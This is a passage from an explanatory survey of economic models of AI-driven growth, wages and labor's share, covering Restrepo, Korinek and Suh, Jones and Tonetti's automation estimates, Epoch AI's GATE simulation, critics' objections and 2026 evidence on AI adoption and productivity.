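Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) reply to Restrepo in *Discussion*. They doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has. Microprocessors became 52 percent faster per year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 percent faster per year between 2015 and 2018. Chips that work in parallel, such as those used for AI, have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms can partly make up for slower progress in hardware. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power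 would have, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of 45.

Thompson and colleagues add that some tasks may need enormous amounts of computing power. Their example is the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, on which the best AI system had scored 16 percent and people averaged 62 percent. Later systems have scored well above 16 percent, so the example is out of date. In the same reply, they also argue that firms will leave a task to people if the machine costs more. This argument is closer to Zeira's original model and does not depend on the test. They cite an estimate that machines will remain more expensive than people for many computer vision tasks for decades, even if the cost of automating those tasks halves every year.

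Faster innovation could also weaken the incentive to innovate. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which each innovation takes over the profits of the previous one and requires two steps, the first done by machines and the second by human researchers. If AI makes the first step almost instantaneous, each innovation earns profits so briefly that nobody pays for the second step, and growth tapers off. Public funding of research would reduce this problem. Automating the second step would not remove it entirely, because companies would still need profits to pay for computing power.

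Even a real explosion might not show up in GDP. Statisticians adjust GDP for inflation by comparing the prices of products that exist in two successive periods, so they mostly miss what people gain when a product first appears. If AI invented new products ever faster but did not make existing ones cheaper to produce, living standards could rise ever faster while measured growth stayed the same. An explosion would show up in GDP if machines also built more machines to make existing products.

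### Simulations of AI-driven growth

The research organization Epoch AI built these feedbacks into *GATE* (2025), a simulation that users can run under their own assumptions. In the model, investment in chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute", computing power adjusted for better algorithms. More effective compute allows AI to perform a larger fraction of tasks and provides more "digital workers" for each. The additional output pays for further investment.

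The simulation includes several of the obstacles discussed above. Tasks can be weak links, rapid investment is costly, energy limits computing, and production can require an input such as land that investment cannot increase. Users also choose how much effective compute full automation would take, so the simulated growth rates depend heavily on their assumptions.

Some of the fixed assumptions make growth faster and others make it slower. In the standard version, a planner who knows the future chooses investment to benefit all households, whereas actual investors are uncertain and may invest less. Epoch AI offers optional settings for uncertainty and for underinvestment in research. The simulation also leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes growth slower. It has no new tasks for workers, which kept labor's share from vanishing in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model.

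Davidson and colleagues study an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes research in others more productive. They identify two feedback loops, one through technology and one through the higher output that finances more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. This generalizes the condition of Aghion and colleagues, whose model had only one research sector.

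Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. If AI performs all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, a singularity follows within six years. This result depends on complete automation of software research, and the simulation does not predict when that will happen. Because the share for other sectors is so small, growth in this simulation could explode while people still do nearly all the work outside software research.

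### Wages and labor's share when machines can do everything

Explosive growth could raise or lower wages, because full automation would raise output per worker but lower labor's share of it. Trammell and Korinek conclude that the outcome depends on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technological change.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. In their model, artificial general intelligence (AGI) could perform every task that people can. In his 2024 slides for the Joint Vienna Institute, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI*, Korinek describes the approach as a task-based model in the tradition of Zeira and of Acemoglu and Restrepo.

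Automation lowers wages in the model by displacing workers, while the accumulation of capital raises them by making the remaining workers scarcer relative to machines. If automation is slow enough, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit to the complexity of the tasks people can perform and machines reach it, wages collapse. They can fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh add that automating productivity growth may raise the incomes of both workers and owners of capital, while a shortage of inputs that nobody can produce may worsen the decline in wages.

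Restrepo is more optimistic about wages, though not about labor's share. He defines AGI as knowing how to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power. In his model, the economy could grow indefinitely without supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, but not without bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food. As computing power expands, machines take on some of every kind of bottleneck work, because the economy could not keep growing if only a fixed number of people did it. Some supplementary work may stay entirely with people.

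If all work is bottleneck work, output eventually becomes

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replicate everything workers do, and A is output per unit of computing power. Labor and computing power now add up instead of multiplying, so the economy can grow without more workers. A worker earns the value of the computing power she saves. If replicating her work takes computing power that costs $40,000 a year, her wage is $40,000, even if she earned twice that while no machine could do her job. People in supplementary work earn less than the cost of replicating them, since firms would otherwise automate their jobs.

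Labor's share is H/(Q + H), where Q is computing power and H is the computing power equivalent to human labor. The share falls toward zero as Q grows. Restrepo illustrates this with estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. By those estimates, eight billion people are equivalent to 80,000 to 8 million times the computing capacity he gives for today, so computing power would have to grow by that factor before labor's share fell to half.

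Wages can still rise while labor's share of income disappears. In an extension where AI also does research, a constant fraction of computing power goes to science. If φ is −2 and computing power grows by 30 percent a year, productivity grows by 10 percent a year and output by 40 percent. Wages rise with productivity, at 10 percent a year.

This growth is fast but not explosive, because Restrepo assumes that computing power grows at a constant rate. In the models of Aghion and colleagues, a constant fraction of output goes into new capital, so capital grows faster when output does. If an economy could turn extra output into more computing power, Restrepo's model would produce an explosion too. The disagreement is therefore about how easily an economy can build more computers, a question that Thompson and colleagues urge researchers to address in future models.

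Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI if labor and computing power are the only scarce inputs. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced as people did before, they would earn their old wages there. A competitive economy already uses workers where they add most to output, so the move could not raise total output. The wages they gave up must therefore have been at least as high as the old ones.

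The argument is valid, but it relies on workers needing nothing except their own labor. If they also need land, energy or minerals, they have to compete for them with the owners of AI, as Restrepo acknowledges. Thompson and colleagues also object that his starting point is an economy with no automation by computers. Today's economy is already partly automated, and his proof does not show that its workers would gain if the rest were automated.

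This explains much of the apparent conflict with Korinek and Suh. Wages can collapse from a high level reached shortly before full automation and still be higher than before automation began. Restrepo also finds that wages for a skill drop suddenly when machines take over its last task, if computing power is plentiful and the only obstacle was not knowing how to automate that task. If computing power is the obstacle, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout.

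As labor's share falls, people's incomes depend increasingly on who owns the machines. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource whose returns everyone shares. The required tax rate falls as capital's share rises. A program that costs 10 percent of GDP takes 30 percent of capital income if capital's share is one-third, 15 percent if it is two-thirds, and little more than 10 percent if almost all income goes to capital. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could by then have overwhelming political power, making such a tax difficult to introduce.

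## Measuring past automation and projecting AI's effect, 2024 to 2026

The models described so far give very different predictions depending on a few numbers, especially how fast machines take over tasks and how strongly the remaining tasks limit output. Two forecasts of AI's effect published in 2024 differ by a factor of more than seven.

### Forecasts for the next decade

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu forecast that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the following decade. In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and calculated 0.7 points a year. After ten years, productivity would be less than 1 percent higher by Acemoglu's forecast and about 7 percent higher by theirs.

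Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving in those tasks, so more optimistic values for both raise the estimate sharply. In a hypothetical example, a 15 percent cost saving in tasks worth 5 percent of GDP raises productivity by 0.75 percent, while a 35 percent saving in tasks worth 20 percent of GDP raises it by 7 percent.

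Later projections range more widely. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer that AI could add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and expect long-run growth of about 7 percent a year. These figures are not directly comparable with the TFP forecasts because GDP also rises when firms invest more.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford, first estimates how much automation contributed to past growth and then uses the results to project the future. Jones also co-wrote the 2019 restatement of Zeira's model. He and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary and have revised them several times. The figures below come from the March 2026 draft unless another date is given.

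### How much of past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti use data on US private business from 1950 to 2023, on agriculture over nearly the same period, and on four industries from 1987 to 2017. Their model combines weak links with Zeira's rule that firms automate a task once a machine is cheaper than a worker. In the model, people and machines both improve, at rates that can differ by task.

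Suppose a worker does a task for $100 a day, and the cost of a machine that does the same task falls by 4 percent a year. The firm switches when the machine also costs $100 a day, so the switch saves nothing at first. Ten years later the machine costs about $66, while the worker would still cost $100. Unlike Zeira's 1998 model, this model still leaves a Solow residual, because machines keep improving after firms adopt them.

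TFP growth therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machine lead

The baseline is the rate at which people get better at their tasks, plus productivity growth from any other source. The machine lead is how much faster machines improve than people do. It is weighted by capital's share of income, because only automated tasks benefit from it.

Neither part is directly observable, so Jones and Tonetti derive limits for both. They begin with the growth of labor productivity, adjusted for changes in labor's share, which was 2.3 percent a year in private business. Some of this growth arose because automation concentrated workers on fewer tasks. To find out how much, they assume that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labor as the average task still done by people. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy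 for machines. If x is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, concentration then contributed at least x/(1−σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With x at 1.7 and σ at 0.3,

baseline ≤ 2.3 − 1.7/0.7 = −0.1

TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 35 percent, so the machine lead was at least (1.2 + 0.1)/0.35, or 3.6 percentage points a year with unrounded inputs. The official statistics already remove the effect of better education, which makes a baseline near zero more plausible. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate without a computer is much better at inverting matrices today than in 1950.

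They then ask what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines and people improved at their historical rates. The products of the automated tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share would have fallen from about a third to almost nothing, instead of reaching 42 percent. As machines improved, the tasks they performed would have made up less and less of the economy's value, and at least 87 percent of TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared.

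Automation thus contributed either nothing or nearly everything, depending on whether the machine's improvement after the switch counts. Jones and Tonetti compare this with new firms' contribution to growth, which is small if only a firm's first year counts and close to 100 percent if every firm founded since 1900 counts as new. For the same reason, the loss is smaller when they freeze automation in 1987: 57 percent of TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50 percent in retail trade and in software, and 20 percent in computers. They also assume that research would have continued as before, although inventors would probably have changed direction if nobody could automate anything new.

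### The two uncertain inputs

Economists mostly estimate the elasticity between capital and labor. This is an upper bound for σ, the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to cheap capital by automating more tasks. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey by Gechert and colleagues (2022) whose preferred estimate is 0.3, estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Alwyn Young (2025), and estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval (2021). They also cite the share of business income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though computing power has grown enormously. The share would have held up better if cheap computing could easily replace other inputs.

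This evidence supports a value below one more firmly than a value of 0.3. Jones and Tonetti still used a baseline of 0.5 in their January 2026 slides.

The other input, the automation rate x, comes from OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches sources and writes reports. Jones and Tonetti had it list tasks that an industry has needed since 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimate the fraction of each task automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The list contains no new tasks, because Jones and Tonetti treat new kinds of work as new ways of doing old tasks. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right that new tasks kept people employed, machines do less than 81 percent of today's work.

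| US private business | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machine lead, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation in 1950, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | not reported |

A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The main finding holds under the changes in σ, but not if the automation rate is half what the AI tool estimated. In that case, machines may still have improved much faster than people, since 0.1 is only a lower limit, but the data would no longer show it. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this measurement the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat it many times to see how much the answers vary, which would reveal inconsistency but not an error that the tool makes every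 time.

### What infinite productivity in some tasks would add

With σ below one, even infinite productivity in some tasks has a limited effect. Call those tasks group 1 and all others group 2, so that output is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁ Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂ Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

Under competition, each group's share of income equals its term on the right divided by the left side. Let s be the share of group 1. As Y₁ goes to infinity, its term goes to zero because the exponent is negative, and only the fraction 1−s of the original sum remains. Solving for output gives

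new output / old output = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP. With σ at 0.5, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) is one, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, which is half of what workers earn. Making that work infinitely productive would raise GDP by a factor of 1.5^(0.3/0.7), or 19 percent, with σ at 0.3, and by 50 percent with σ at 0.5.

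| Income share of the tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| 1/3 (cognitive work) | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| 1/2 | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Jones has used other values of σ elsewhere. According to Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones's essay in that journal says that replacing all cognitive labor would raise GDP by 19 percent if such labor made up half of all inputs. That result matches a σ of 0.2.

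These gains leave out what displaced workers do next, because the formula keeps the output of all other tasks unchanged. If the people and equipment released from cognitive work were equally useful elsewhere, the output of the other tasks would rise by half. The total gain with σ at 0.3 would then be 78 percent instead of 19 percent. An accountant will rarely be as productive as an electrician at wiring a house, so the actual gain is probably between the two figures. The formula also leaves out any effect of AI on research.

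### Two projections

To include research, Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas that improves machines quickly and people slowly. The economy spends part of its output on finding new ideas, so automating production also automates research. One projection continues the historical trend, in which machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The other assumes that the gap is 9.5 points throughout the economy, as it was in the computer industry.

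In a simulation where past trends continue, growth of income per person rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than they would be at constant growth. In a second simulation, where all machines improve as computers did, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The second simulation is better read as a thought experiment than a forecast, because it starts with growth of 4.2 percent in 2020, about twice the actual US trend.

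Each projection has three versions that differ in what finally happens to human work.

| Long-run case | Capital's share of income | Growth if history continues | Growth if all machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines eventually do every task | rises to 100% | explodes after 2100 | explodes before 2060 |
| The human share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it | stays near 36% | rises slowly toward 19% a year | explodes before 2060 |
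| People always do 3% of tasks | falls to zero | rises, then falls to 0.5% a year | rises, then falls to 0.5% a year |

When people always do some of the tasks, workers eventually receive all income, and growth depends on how fast they improve at their remaining tasks, a rate Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5 percent a year. If history continues, growth over the next 75 years will be too similar in the three versions to show which one will occur.

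The 19 percent in the middle row comes from a measure of feedback, Φ, much like the explosion condition of Aghion and colleagues. One percent more ideas makes people 0.5 percent and machines 4.13 percent more productive. The gain from machines counts in proportion to capital's share divided by labor's, about 0.57. Since ideas get harder to find (φ is −2), the total is divided by 1−φ, which is 3:

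Φ = (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3 = 0.95

Growth explodes if Φ exceeds one. If Φ is below one, growth settles at nΦ/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 gives growth of 19 percent a year and a Φ of 0.90 gives 9 percent, so the long-run forecast is extremely sensitive to the inputs. In the January slides Φ was 1.40, which implied an explosion in roughly 178 years, by Jones and Tonetti's estimate. The forecast for 2060 changed much less between the drafts, from a gain of 19 percent to 13 percent.

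The projections had changed again by May. Slides for Jones's talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) show growth of 13 percent by 2040 if machines everywhere improve like computers, while the projection from history barely changed. In the essay of the same title, Jones (2026) adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring its dangers sooner. Most links have to improve before output rises much, but a criminal with a powerful AI system could do harm by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

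### What the critics dispute

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, considers the accounting of the past very reasonable but doubts that the same model can describe AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all machines together, but companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the tasks that limit output. For the same reason, the model cannot represent AI systems that improve AI in particular. Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers can grow through investment, and letting people and machines work on a task together, so that better machines would make people more productive at the tasks that limit growth.

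He also objects that AI may change the parameters. If it helps scientists to find and combine earlier work, φ should rise. This matters a great deal in the long run, since raising φ from −2 to −1, with everything else unchanged, lifts Φ from 0.95 to 1.43. The near-term effect is smaller. Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb for the time until income becomes infinite is 1/((Φ−1)g), where g is the initial growth rate. With Φ at 1.43 and growth at 2 percent, that is still more than a century. Research aimed at bottlenecks could have a faster effect, because it would raise the automation rate directly, but Coey doesn't estimate how large that effect would be and concedes that proposing extensions is much easier than building them.

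The blogger behind Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. He or she argued in July 2026 that σ will stop mattering once the weak links are no longer human labor, and that robots able to do general work as well as a typical person will arrive around 2030. The blogger considers the historical automation rate a poor guide because AI that transfers what it learns between tasks is too recent to appear in data that end between 2017 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti name caring for a confused patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class as work that will probably need people for decades. The blogger expects AI to surpass people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

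The point about σ is correct if investment can expand every input that production still needs. It fails if energy, land or minerals become scarce, because σ then determines how much that scarcity limits output. The blogger expects energy to limit growth eventually, but predicts very fast growth before then.

Jones bases his case for a slower pace on history. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through one great invention after another, and Jones considers it possible that AI will only keep that rate from falling. He still believes that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. This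 history does not rule out general-purpose robots by 2030, which would have no close precedent.

The blogger attributes almost all of the disagreement with Jones to when such robots will arrive. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, reports that among experts more generally, the economic effects of highly capable AI are a larger source of disagreement than the speed of AI progress. Faster progress alone may therefore not settle the argument.

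### Evidence from 2026

AI's abilities have advanced much faster than its measured economic effects. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Yet only a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large".

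The index comes closest to measuring how productive machines are at tasks that people now do. Whole projects are chains of weak links. If each project consisted of ten steps that all had to succeed, the rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent would correspond to a rise in the success rate per step from 69 to 92 percent. The index covers only work that people can do remotely, and it does not measure how many tasks firms have handed over to machines. It also cannot be used to estimate σ, because it does not measure how much the rest of the economy gains when these projects become cheap.

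The adoption figure does not measure the share of tasks that are automated, because it counts a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters the same as one that has automated most of its office work. Nobody has yet measured the automation rate for 2026 the way Jones and Tonetti did for earlier decades.

Furman's judgment is about productivity, which the models predict, but most of them are compatible with small gains at this stage. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a newly automated task adds almost nothing at first, so the share of automated tasks could be rising quickly with little effect on TFP. The projection based on computers is easier to test, because it puts growth above 6 percent by 2030.
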